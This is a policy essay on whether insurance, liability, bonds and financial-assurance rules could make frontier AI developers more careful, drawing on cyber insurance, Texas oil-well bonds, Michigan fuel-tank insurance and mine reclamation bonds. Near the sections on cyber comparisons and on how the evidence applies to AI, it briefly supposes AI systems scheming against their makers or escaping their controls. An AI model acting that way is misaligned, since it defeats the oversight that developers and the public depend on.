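Compulsory insurance, pooled liability and investor bonds all depend on people with money at risk finding out how dangerous an AI system is and making its developer more careful. Insurers have spent more than twenty years trying to do the same for computer security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers largely failed at this and would probably struggle at least as much with AI. Daniel Schwarcz is an insurance law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University.

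The dispute over whether insurers improve safety is older than AI insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) proposed that insurers could set safety standards better than government in some fields because they are better at gathering the necessary information. Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz took the opposite view in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One of their objections, as Trout recounts it, is that an insurer gains too little from safety work. If an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium without paying for the improvement, or the client may decide it no longer needs insurance.

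Skeptics also think that much of insurers' safety work only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. A deductible, the part of each loss that policyholders pay themselves, gives them a reason to be careful, but Abraham and Schwarcz regard it as the absence of insurance for that part of the loss. In their view, insurance improves safety only if clients are more careful than they would be without a policy. Insurance can meet that standard more easily when the client is a judgment-proof developer, which has too little reason to be careful to begin with.

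### The hopes for cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. People whose data had leaked began to sue, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security thought cyber insurance so promising that it gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Government and industry expected insurers to learn from claims which defenses worked and to offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also revise their requirements every year, far faster than officials could change a regulation. Weil expects AI insurers to do much the same.

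The cyber insurance market has grown. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone and expect AI insurance to develop in a similar way. But their prediction is only about whether companies will be able to buy cover. Schwarcz and Wolff find that cyber insurance helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability but did little to make their computers more secure.

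### Missing data and crude prices

The law required companies to report leaks of personal data but not most other attacks. Many kept quiet about extortion and espionage to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore had little idea how often such attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods as defenses improved, so insurers could not reliably predict future claims from past ones.

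Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) predicts similar gaps for AI. Self-driving car crashes are hard to hide, and insurers may learn to price them well. But if a criminal uses an AI system to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never know that AI was involved.

Cyber insurers judged a client's security mostly by sending it a long questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if some old accounts lacked it. Closer inspection required expertise that few insurers had, and brokers and clients pressed them to keep the process light. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price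 AI Liability Coverage* reports that much AI cover is already priced this way, on revenue, staff numbers, sector and past claims, with no assessment of how the AI model behaves.

An insurer can make money like this without making anyone safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that it covers 1,000 companies of the same size. Half have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million, and the other half, whose security is weaker, have a 3% chance. Claims average $20 million a year. If every company pays $40,000 a year, the insurer pays out half of what it collects, which is a normal result. A company with weak security could reach the safer level by spending $12,000 a year, which would save the insurer an average of $20,000 a year. But the company's premium would stay at $40,000, so it has little financial reason to spend the money.

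### The ransomware claims

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. On policies that covered only cyber risks, claims and related legal costs rose to 73% of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42% over the previous five years, according to Fitch Ratings figures reported by Carrier Management (2021). The average payment on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $359,000 in a year. Claims averaged 66.9% of premiums among the 20 largest cyber insurers but reached 114.1% for the worst hit, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

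Insurers responded by doubling or tripling premiums for many clients. Total US cyber premiums grew 61% in 2021, to about $6.5 billion, according to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

Trout blames the pandemic for these losses. Companies sent staff home to work on poorly protected systems, and criminals took advantage. He points out that insurers absorbed about $3 billion in claims from the 2017 NotPetya attack without much trouble, and that their results later returned to normal. The timing fits his explanation fairly well, since the largest insurers' claims were only 44.6% of premiums in 2019. Even in 2020, most insurers collected more in premiums than they paid in claims.

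But his explanation supports only the view that insurers can usually set a workable average price, not that they knew which clients were careless. An AI insurer could also be surprised by events outside its industry, and it might not be able to correct its prices afterward. Cyber insurers could raise premiums after a bad year because their losses had come in thousands of modest claims, whereas one enormous AI claim could bankrupt the insurer.

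### How lawyers kept findings from insurers

Insurers often didn't learn which defenses had failed, even from claims. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines why, drawing on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others.

A company that discovers an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline. A law firm typically answers, recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hires them on the company's behalf. American law protects many communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court, and the protection can extend to experts who help the lawyer give advice. Insurers brought lawyers in early because lawsuits were once the main expense. In 2015, companies that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million each on legal costs, slightly more than on detecting and investigating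 it.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers "virtually never" receive written findings from the investigators. Lawyers brief them by telephone instead, fearing that sharing a document would end its legal protection. Most insurers accept this because they would have to pay if a damaging report helped someone win a lawsuit. Some also worry about losing customers. One underwriter, whose company redesigned its approach to ransomware after the losses of 2020, said the new model came from personal understanding "and not from real data".

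*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a second paper that draws on some of the same interviews, reports that one of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. In many cases no report exists. One lawyer used to have reports written about 75% of the time but, after a court ruling on a breach at Capital One, went without them at least 75% of the time. The paper also describes a long argument over whether a report could include the statement that a server was vulnerable.

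Interviews cannot show how many later attacks this secrecy made possible, and some interviewees thought it did no harm. Insurers also gave small companies quick access to investigators, typically at a 30% discount. Still, the interviews help explain why insurers learned much less from claims than officials had hoped in 2012.

### Lowering liability without lowering harm

An AI insurer could lack a financial reason to require a precaution even when it would prevent more harm than it costs. Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and victims could prove negligence half the time. Expected harm is $2 million a year, but expected liability is only $1 million. A precaution costing $0.3 million a year would cut the chance of an accident by a quarter. It would prevent $0.5 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $0.25 million, so the insurer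 would not insist on it.

Now suppose lawyers charging $0.1 million could keep enough out of writing to halve the victims' chance of winning. The insurer would save $0.5 million, so it would pay for the lawyers, but the public would be no safer. The public might even be in more danger, because the developer's engineers would have no written account of what had gone wrong.

Under strict liability, the precaution would save the insurer the full $0.5 million, so it would be worth its cost. Lawyers could still dispute whether the AI system caused the harm, so strict liability would reduce the problem but not remove it.

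*The Dark Side of Insurance* makes the harsher accusation that insurers may deliberately keep long-term risks high because nobody would buy insurance without them. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this. The skeptical case does not depend on this accusation, since the insurer in the example was only trying to save money.

### Paying twice for the same injury

New York University law professor Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability for companies that sell AI products would make many customers pay twice to insure against the same injury. Many legal scholars favor strict liability because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Geistfeld replies that many victims already have health insurance or other policies that pay for their injuries. Strict liability would make the seller insure against the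 same injuries and pass the premium on to customers through higher prices.

Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make products safer, but argues that people would still be worse off if they valued the extra safety less than the extra cost of insurance. The duplication is smaller where a health insurer can recover its money from the company at fault, but each recovery also has legal costs.

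This is a good argument against strict liability for every injury that an AI product causes, and it fits Shavell's doubts about insurance requirements that mainly protect a firm's own customers. It is weaker against a rule for rare catastrophes, because many of the victims would not be customers and much of their loss could fall outside any policy they held. Trout's proposal, which limits strict liability to a few kinds of disaster, would cause far less duplication than a general rule.

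### What the skeptics want instead

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report harm from AI and carry out audits and tests. They think the United States lost twenty years by waiting for insurers to collect data on cyberattacks. Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report these attacks only in 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff praise a 2025 California law that puts little weight on liability and requires large AI developers to disclose their risks and safeguards.

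Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers, including how to choose safeguards and how to prevent a catastrophe. This weakens their claim that direct regulation is "the only viable path" to changing how companies protect their AI models. Their case for compulsory reporting is stronger, because a government can order a company to disclose what its lawyers would keep from an insurer and, unlike an insurer, does not risk losing customers by asking. However, reports of small incidents may reveal little about a disaster that has never happened.

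Reporting is also compatible with insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff say better data would have strengthened the cyber insurance industry, and Trout supports disclosure rules for the same reason. He also accepts that private regulation might leave government with too little expertise of its own. However, insurers have sometimes campaigned for stricter laws, as they did for compulsory airbags.

### Is cyber the right comparison?

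Trout thinks insurers would have better reasons to investigate frontier AI developers than they have to investigate cyber clients. Cyber insurers sell many small policies and cannot afford to study each client closely, but only a few AI developers would need catastrophe cover. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer cannot wait for claims to learn whether it charged enough for a $2 billion catastrophe, so it has to work out in advance how one might happen. Trout also cites research in which insurance seemed to reduce severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, though it sometimes increased minor pollution.

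He also expects insurers to do the most good when the victims are outside the insured company. A company with poor computer security suffers much of the damage itself, so even without insurance it has more reason to improve than a developer whose system harms strangers.

These differences answer the complaint that insurers will not bother to look closely, but they do not show that an insurer would know what to look for. Trout concedes that insurers may be unable to price each developer's precautions. He argues that even a crude premium would discourage reckless growth if it rose with the scale of a company's operations. But his $2 billion policy would cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue at most 1% of that revenue, which would hardly slow the developer down.

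Trout says cyber insurers have also improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. They broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

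A requirement like this can work where a discount does not. The insurer with 1,000 clients could refuse to cover the weaker half until they spent the $12,000. Its claims would fall from $20 million to $10 million a year, and it could cut the premium to $20,000. The companies that had to improve would then pay $32,000 in total instead of $40,000.

Neither Trout nor Tech Policy Press measures how much of the change was due to insurers, and fear of ransomware would have led many companies to adopt the same controls anyway. Still, the evidence suggests that insurers can spread a precaution once experts agree that it works. This may apply to some AI precautions, such as Trout's example of defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). But an insurer cannot require a reliable way to control a highly capable system if nobody has found one. Trout expects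 AI insurers to face fewer intelligent adversaries than cyber insurers do, at least if AI systems are not scheming against their makers. However, a disaster caused by such scheming is one of those a catastrophe policy would be meant to cover.

Trout largely agrees with the skeptics about the lawyers. He thinks only legislation can solve the problem, through disclosure rules and liability without fault. His precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and insurers' engineers began working to prevent them. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery probably explains some of the decline, but insurers had less to gain from arguing about fault under these laws.

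According to Trout, the skeptics accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses. The mutual he prefers would avoid several of the faults they found in cyber insurance, since it would have expert staff and no competitors. The cyber record is more damaging to Weil's plan, which relies on competition to make insurers accurate. Cyber insurers had far more claims to learn from than AI catastrophe insurers would have, yet competition discouraged them from inspecting their clients closely. Compulsory insurance would stop developers from going without cover, but they could still choose the insurer that asked the fewest questions.

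## Whether financial requirements make firms more careful

Most of the evidence on cyber insurance comes from interviews and market figures, without a comparison between insured companies and similar uninsured ones. Oil wells and underground fuel tanks offer better evidence. In 2002 Texas began requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, and in 1995 Michigan made tank owners buy private insurance. Economists could count leaks and abandoned wells before and after each change and compare the counts with those in neighboring states.

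### Oil and gas bonds in Texas

When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to seal it to protect groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the unsealed well is called an orphan well. Many Texas producers were too small to pay for the damage such a well could do. In the late 1990s, the smallest fifth each had revenue below about $27,000 a year. In the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the economist Judson Boomhower estimates the expected damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, though the estimate rests on many assumptions.

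In June 2001, Texas passed a law that extended a partial bond requirement, in place since 1991, to all oil and gas producers. From March 2002, each company had to post a bond when it next renewed its yearly license. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. For a year, some producers had bonds and others did not yet, depending only on their renewal month. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these staggered deadlines to measure the bonds' effects.

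In 2002, the year the rule took effect, about 15% of producers already active before 1997 left the industry, compared with 7% to 9% a year in the previous four years. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth, whose exit rate was the same as the year before. Exits then fell to between 5% and 6% a year, so some of the companies that left in 2002 might have left soon anyway.

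The smallest four-fifths of companies also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Boomhower made the same comparison for the three years before and the three years after, and found no clear drop at license renewal. Small companies sold many of their leases (the rights to produce from a piece of land). Among the smallest three-fifths of companies, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, up from the usual 9%. For their better leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records.

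Pollution fell too. The number of wells orphaned each month by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of companies. The number of blowouts, in which a well goes out of control, fell by about two-thirds per active drilling rig.

The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on pollution. Boomhower dates the fall in violations and blowouts from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to post a bond. The law could still have caused the fall. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of cover depended partly on a driller's safety record, so producers had a reason to improve their records before buying it. But the timing also means that anything else that changed in mid-2001 might be responsible. Boomhower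 checked the other rules Texas introduced around then and found them mostly procedural. Compared with Louisiana, which had no such law, blowouts in Texas fell by about half. The records did not link blowouts to companies reliably enough to show whether small producers accounted for the drop.

The count of orphan wells is also incomplete, because it comes from a 2014 list that omits wells the state had already plugged. The state had more time to plug older orphans, so the real improvement may have been larger, unless bond money helped the state plug recent ones faster.

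Some small drillers became more careful, but the ones with the worst records left, which accounts for part of the gain. The bonds had these effects even though they were far too small to pay for the clean-up, covering only a sixth of the state's costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). A modest requirement can evidently change an industry if it is large relative to the companies that have to meet it.

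### Underground fuel tanks in Michigan

Federal rules issued in 1988 required gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay $1 million for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up state funds that let owners meet this requirement for about $100 per tank a year. The fee was the same for a new fiberglass tank as for a rusting steel one, and fuel taxes covered most of the funds' costs. Owners therefore met the requirement without gaining any financial reason to prevent leaks.

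By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One company's rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 on that year's premium. Yin and colleagues estimate that delaying a $100,000 replacement for a year was worth about $2,700 to the owner, which made waiting profitable under the state fund but not under private insurance.

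| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards for tanks were getting stricter. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

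About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. In Michigan these sites cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar sites in Illinois hardly changed theirs. The other half came from sites that closed. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leaking more.

Michigan also started with more old tanks, so it stood to gain more from anything that got rid of them, including a December 1998 federal deadline for corrosion protection. A stricter comparison assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, which means roughly 2,000 avoided leaks instead of 3,200. That is still a substantial effect, and the gap between the two states began to narrow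 in 1996, well before the federal deadline.

Other doubts are harder to settle. Only one state changed its policy, so something else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed. Installation dates are missing for over half the tanks in Illinois and almost two-thirds of those in Indiana, which weakens the evidence about old tanks more than it weakens the leak counts. Owners might also have hidden leaks, since reporting one raised their premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day, inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers usually tested the soil before they bought a site.

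Owners in all three states faced the same federal requirement, so the study measures the effect of pricing by risk, not the effect of having to be insured. If a legislature set up an AI pool that charged developers mainly by size, or a government backstop sold at a flat rate, the scheme would resemble the Illinois fund more than Michigan's insurers.

### An assurance bond in a computer game

There is much less evidence for assurance bonds. *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) tested them with a computer game. Thirty-six people played it 101 times. They included US Environmental Protection Agency staff, students, and scientists in the United States and Sweden.

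Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, the company paid for environmental damage after it occurred, and a random factor determined what share of the damage it paid for. At some point between years 20 and 40, the rules changed to require the company to deposit a sum based on the worst case, with a yearly refund if it had polluted less than that. The score was total profit divided by total waste.

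Even with nobody playing, the simulation scored better under the bond (9.7) than under the old rules (4.6), so Cornwell and Costanza subtracted those baselines. They report that, after this adjustment, companies produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit under the old rules as under the bond.

This result probably exaggerates the bond's effect. The bond always came second, and players scored better the more games they played, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The game also paused when the rules changed, which gave players a chance to rethink their strategy.

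Subtracting the baselines does not make the two scores comparable either. The program took payments for damage out of the company's profits before the change and out of the bond afterwards. A player who halved waste without affecting profit would double the score in either phase, adding 4.6 points before the change and 9.7 after it. The same improvement therefore looks about twice as large under the bond.

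Cornwell and Costanza also expected the bond to help most when the old penalties were least certain, which is the main argument for bonds over ordinary liability. They found no such pattern, but the game was a poor test of that argument because players did not know how uncertain the penalties were. The game also did not test whether a regulator would return the money, because the computer paid every refund by formula.

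### Moving the danger to a company with less to lose

A firm can also respond to liability by putting its dangerous work in a company with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to hazards that cause disease slowly. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The figure is rough because industries differ in many other ways. It also describes firms that faced liability without having to show they could pay, a gap that financial assurance is supposed to close.

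Newer evidence suggests that weak requirements leave much of that gap open. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold and tended to go to smaller companies.

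Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had stayed with the same operator. The gap was about 9 points when a large company had sold the well to a small one, compared with wells that large companies kept. Small companies with lower costs can keep old wells producing for longer, which could explain some of these sales but not why wells that had already stopped producing went unplugged. However, large companies may have sold wells that were already in worse shape, so the sale itself may not account for the whole difference.

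Companies can also move obligations among themselves. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, which took over aging wells in New Mexico in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Its leaders moved assets and debts between companies they managed, and 401 wells remain, many of them idle.

Splitting of this kind does not seem to explain the Texas results. Of the 10,489 producers Boomhower studied, 1,175 were officially linked to at least one other, and treating linked companies as one made little difference to the results. This check would have missed companies that concealed their links.

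Borrowing can also let a company avoid paying for harm it causes. If the company pledges everything it owns to its lenders, they may be paid first after an accident, leaving nothing for the victims. Texas prevents this by putting the state's claim for clean-up costs ahead of the lenders' claims. An AI law that relied on a developer's own assets would need a similar rule.

A frontier developer could put a risky model in a thinly funded subsidiary, or license it to a start-up that offers it to the public. The law could hold the company that trained the model responsible no matter who ran it, and require parent companies to guarantee their subsidiaries' liabilities. This should be easier to enforce than the rules for old wells, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model and regulators would usually know which one had trained a given model.

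### How far the evidence applies to AI

Texas and Michigan had thousands of companies and regular accidents. Suppose five frontier developers each had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Over eight years, the length of the Michigan follow-up, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.4. An insurance rule as effective as Michigan's would reduce that to about 0.3, a difference nobody could detect. Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as security breaches or systems escaping their controls, but they would have to assume that whatever prevents those also prevents catastrophes.

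Engineers had also established that old, bare steel tanks corrode, so insurers in Michigan could set a sensible price from a tank's age and material. Nobody has found a measure of an AI model that predicts catastrophe nearly as well.

Insurance had another advantage in these industries because officials could not monitor every firm. Michigan had 21 inspectors for thousands of sites. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* argues that safety rules alone did not work for fuel tanks because there were too few inspectors, and that fines failed because small firms could escape them through bankruptcy. If a government can hire people with the right skills, it could assign a team of inspectors to each frontier developer and would have less need for insurers to monitor them.

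In Texas, the largest fifth of producers, which included any with revenue above about $1 million a year, changed little because they already had better records and more to lose relative to the damage they might do. A $50 billion developer that could cause $500 billion of harm is more like the smaller producers, because it has much less to lose than the harm it could cause. The Texas result therefore doesn't show that financial requirements have no effect on big companies.

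Size may also protect an AI developer less than it protects an oil company. In Boomhower's model, a producer with many wells is unlikely to have accidents at most of them at once, so income from the good wells can pay for damage from the bad ones. An AI developer may run the same system for millions of customers, and all of them would be exposed to any flaw in it.

A requirement's effect on a large developer depends on how much money the developer stands to save by taking each precaution. Michigan's premiums were small compared with the cost of a gas station, but they mattered because replacing a tank a year early was also cheap. If careful developers paid the lowest rate that insurers quoted to Trout and careless ones paid the highest, the difference on a $2 billion policy would be $80 million a year. That could pay for a lot of extra testing and security, but not for the $1 billion precaution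 in the earlier example.

The gains from weak companies leaving the market are the least likely to carry over to AI. An oil field cannot move out of Texas, and when small drillers gave up their leases, companies with better records took over most of the production. If an AI developer closed because it could not get insurance, its staff and customers would go to its rivals, some of them abroad. The effect on the danger would depend on which rivals they chose, and the company least able to afford insurance does not necessarily have the most dangerous models.

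## Whether the money is there when a mine or well closes

The Texas bonds made some drillers more careful but covered only a fraction of the state's clean-up costs. There are decades of evidence from American mines and wells on whether a requirement provides enough money, because operators must restore the land when they finish and many have gone bankrupt before doing so.

### How a coal reclamation bond works

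Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a coal company must submit a reclamation plan to get a permit to mine. Reclamation usually means refilling the pit, returning the ground to roughly its original shape and replanting it. The regulator, normally a state agency, estimates the cost of carrying out the plan. The company then provides a bond for that amount, so that the regulator can do the work if the company doesn't.

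Regulators held $10.2 billion of coal mine reclamation bonds in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Surety companies backed 76% of the total, and cash, letters of credit and other collateral backed 12%. The other 12% were self-bonds, the coal industry's form of self-insurance.

Most regulators that GAO interviewed review each bond at least every two and a half years, or when the mining plan changes. In 2017 Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbor. A review of a mine on Navajo land added $5.7 million to its bond, partly for the cost of bringing in machinery, which an earlier estimate had mistakenly left out.

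The regulator releases the bond in stages as the company completes the work. An inspector can check the regrading at once, but the company must also show that the new plants have grown successfully for five years, or ten in dry areas. If the company abandons the job, it forfeits the bond, and the regulator collects the money or lets the surety do the work. The company still owes any cost above the bond, but by then it may have no money left to pay it.

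Hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, occupy more than 815,000 acres of federal land, according to *Reclamation Bonds* (Early and Gorton, 2022). GAO found that federal bonding rules for these mines broadly resemble those for coal but do not allow self-bonds.

### Bonds smaller than the bill

Coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Officials did not yet know the outcome for the rest. Among bonds with known outcomes, about three in ten were too small. GAO did not collect data on the size of the shortfalls, and its percentages exclude bond pools, in which companies may post less than the full cost and pay into a shared fund.

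Earlier bonds covered much less of the cost of reclamation. In the first decade of the 1977 act, according to Boyd, bonds in Pennsylvania averaged $730 an acre while reclamation cost $6,200. At those rates, an operator who abandoned a 100-acre mine would lose a $73,000 bond but avoid $620,000 of work. GAO told Congress in 1986 that states were accepting operators' cost estimates without checking them. The Environmental Protection Agency found a similar problem at landfills, where 89 of 100 facilities had underestimated their closing costs, by $450 million in total. A company that estimates its own costs has a reason to choose a low figure, because a lower estimate makes its bond cheaper.

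The best-known failure in hardrock mining is the Summitville mine in Colorado, which its owner abandoned in 1993. Boyd puts the clean-up at $150 million to $180 million, far more than the mine's bond could pay. At the Zortman-Landusky mine in Montana, regulators raised the bond almost fiftyfold, from $750 an acre in 1982 to $37,000 in 1998. A bond that starts so low gives little protection if the company fails before regulators raise it.

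Water pollution is harder to budget for than moving earth, because a mine may leak acid for decades. Under the coal law, regulators may not approve a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the first bond includes nothing for treating it. If the pollution appears anyway, regulators must ask the company for more money, often when the coal is running out and the company has little left.

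Even a small increase in a bond can come too late for the company to pay it. In 2014 Utah asked a coal company to add about $195,000 to its $445,000 bond. The company had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never paid the increase. Luckily for the state, it expects the original bond to be enough.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A state may accept a self-bond from a coal company with a record of solvency. The company must have a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country. When federal officials approved these rules in 1983, they thought such companies were unlikely to go bankrupt. They also hoped regulators could apply the tests without hiring financial experts.

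In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest American coal companies, which together had about $2 billion in self-bonds, filed for bankruptcy. To decide whether a company qualified for self-bonding, regulators had tested the finances of the subsidiary that ran the mine. They did not require information about its parent, although a parent in trouble could draw on the subsidiary's assets.

The 25% limit could also fail because state regulators might not know how much a company had promised in other states. Suppose a company with a net worth of $2 billion offers $400 million of self-bonds in each of three states. Each offer is below the $500 million limit, but together they total $1.2 billion, or 60% of the company's net worth.

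A self-bond can be hard to replace. Wyoming ruled in 2015 that one company had stopped meeting the tests for self-bonding. It ordered the company to find other backing for the $411 million it had guaranteed itself, but the company went bankrupt first. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid bond, reasoning that a working mine was more likely to cover its own reclamation costs. In return, the state got a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company was liquidated. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

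The public avoided a $2 billion loss only because the three companies survived. They reorganized and replaced their self-bonds, or were expected to replace them. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* reports that self-bonds fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion after the bankruptcies. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds.

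The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees mining on much of the country's federal land, had already banned new self-bonds for hardrock mines in 2001 after similar bankruptcies. Its Nevada office still held $200 million in corporate guarantees in 2004 and considered them "not effective" for minimizing the government's losses, according to Walkins (2019), a public comment to Idaho's regulators.

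*Self-insuring environmental liabilities* (Mackie and Fogleman, 2016) explains why a regulator may recover little or nothing when a self-insured company is liquidated under the law of England and Wales. The liquidator pays secured lenders first, can disclaim "onerous property" (property that brings more burdens than value), and can challenge some payments or security that the company gave the regulator before it failed. A regulator that notices the danger late and demands a deposit may therefore have to give it back. The paper points to a better arrangement for Britain's offshore oil and gas installations, where the law protects money set aside for decommissioning from the company's other creditors.

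### When the guarantor fails

A surety bond depends on the surety's own solvency. Between 1982 and 1986, 10 to 15 sureties that served surface mines became insolvent, leaving $36 million of bonds without backing. Such failures are usually uncommon. From 1984 to 1990, the US Treasury removed just under 1% of sureties from its approved list each year, mostly because of weak finances.

But a surety's failure can do a lot of damage if many companies rely on it. In 2000 the Treasury removed Frontier Insurance Company from the list. Frontier had written $680 million of bonds for AEI Resources, the fourth-largest American producer of coal for energy. Frontier also provided about half the financial assurance of Safety-Kleen, which ran roughly 30% of the country's waste management facilities. Neither company had managed to replace its bonds when Boyd wrote in 2001.

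Frontier's failure also left AEI without acceptable bonds, which lowered its credit rating and made other sureties even less willing to issue bonds for it. Safety-Kleen was already bankrupt, and the Environmental Protection Agency faced the same choice Wyoming later faced. It could close the company's sites for lacking valid bonds, but that would cut off the income that might pay to clean them up.

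Sureties can also stop selling bonds. FindLaw describes congressional hearings in July 2002 where the accepted view was that most hardrock mine operators could hardly get surety bonds. The market for coal surety bonds evidently recovered, since sureties backed three-quarters of coal bonds by 2017. GAO considers surety bonds a low to moderate risk to the government and self-bonds a relatively high one. But a surety for four Alabama mines failed, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000 of the $760,000 it was owed.

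### Oil and gas wells

Until 2024, a company could drill on a federal lease with a $10,000 bond, or cover all its federal wells in a state with a $25,000 bond. Those minimums had not changed in more than 60 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025). In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised them to $150,000 and $500,000. In June 2026 it proposed to restore the old amounts.

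| Minimum federal bond | Before 2024 | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| All wells in a state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Statewide bond per well, for a company with 100 wells | $250 | $5,000 | $250 |

Plugging and decommissioning a well costs between $35,000 and $200,000, according to Bureau research cited in Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM’s Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates*. The old statewide bond would not pay for even one well. The 2024 statewide minimum would pay for 14 wells at the lowest cost or two at the highest. The campaign group calculates that a 1960 dollar is worth $10.95 today, so most of the increase in the bond for a single lease only made up for inflation.

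The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that high minimums tie up capital and discourage drilling. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, small operators had complained that the surety market did not help them meet the 2024 bond amounts. The Bureau says it can still demand larger bonds from risky companies when it reviews them. For example, its current policy calls for a full bond when more than half of a company's wells are idle.

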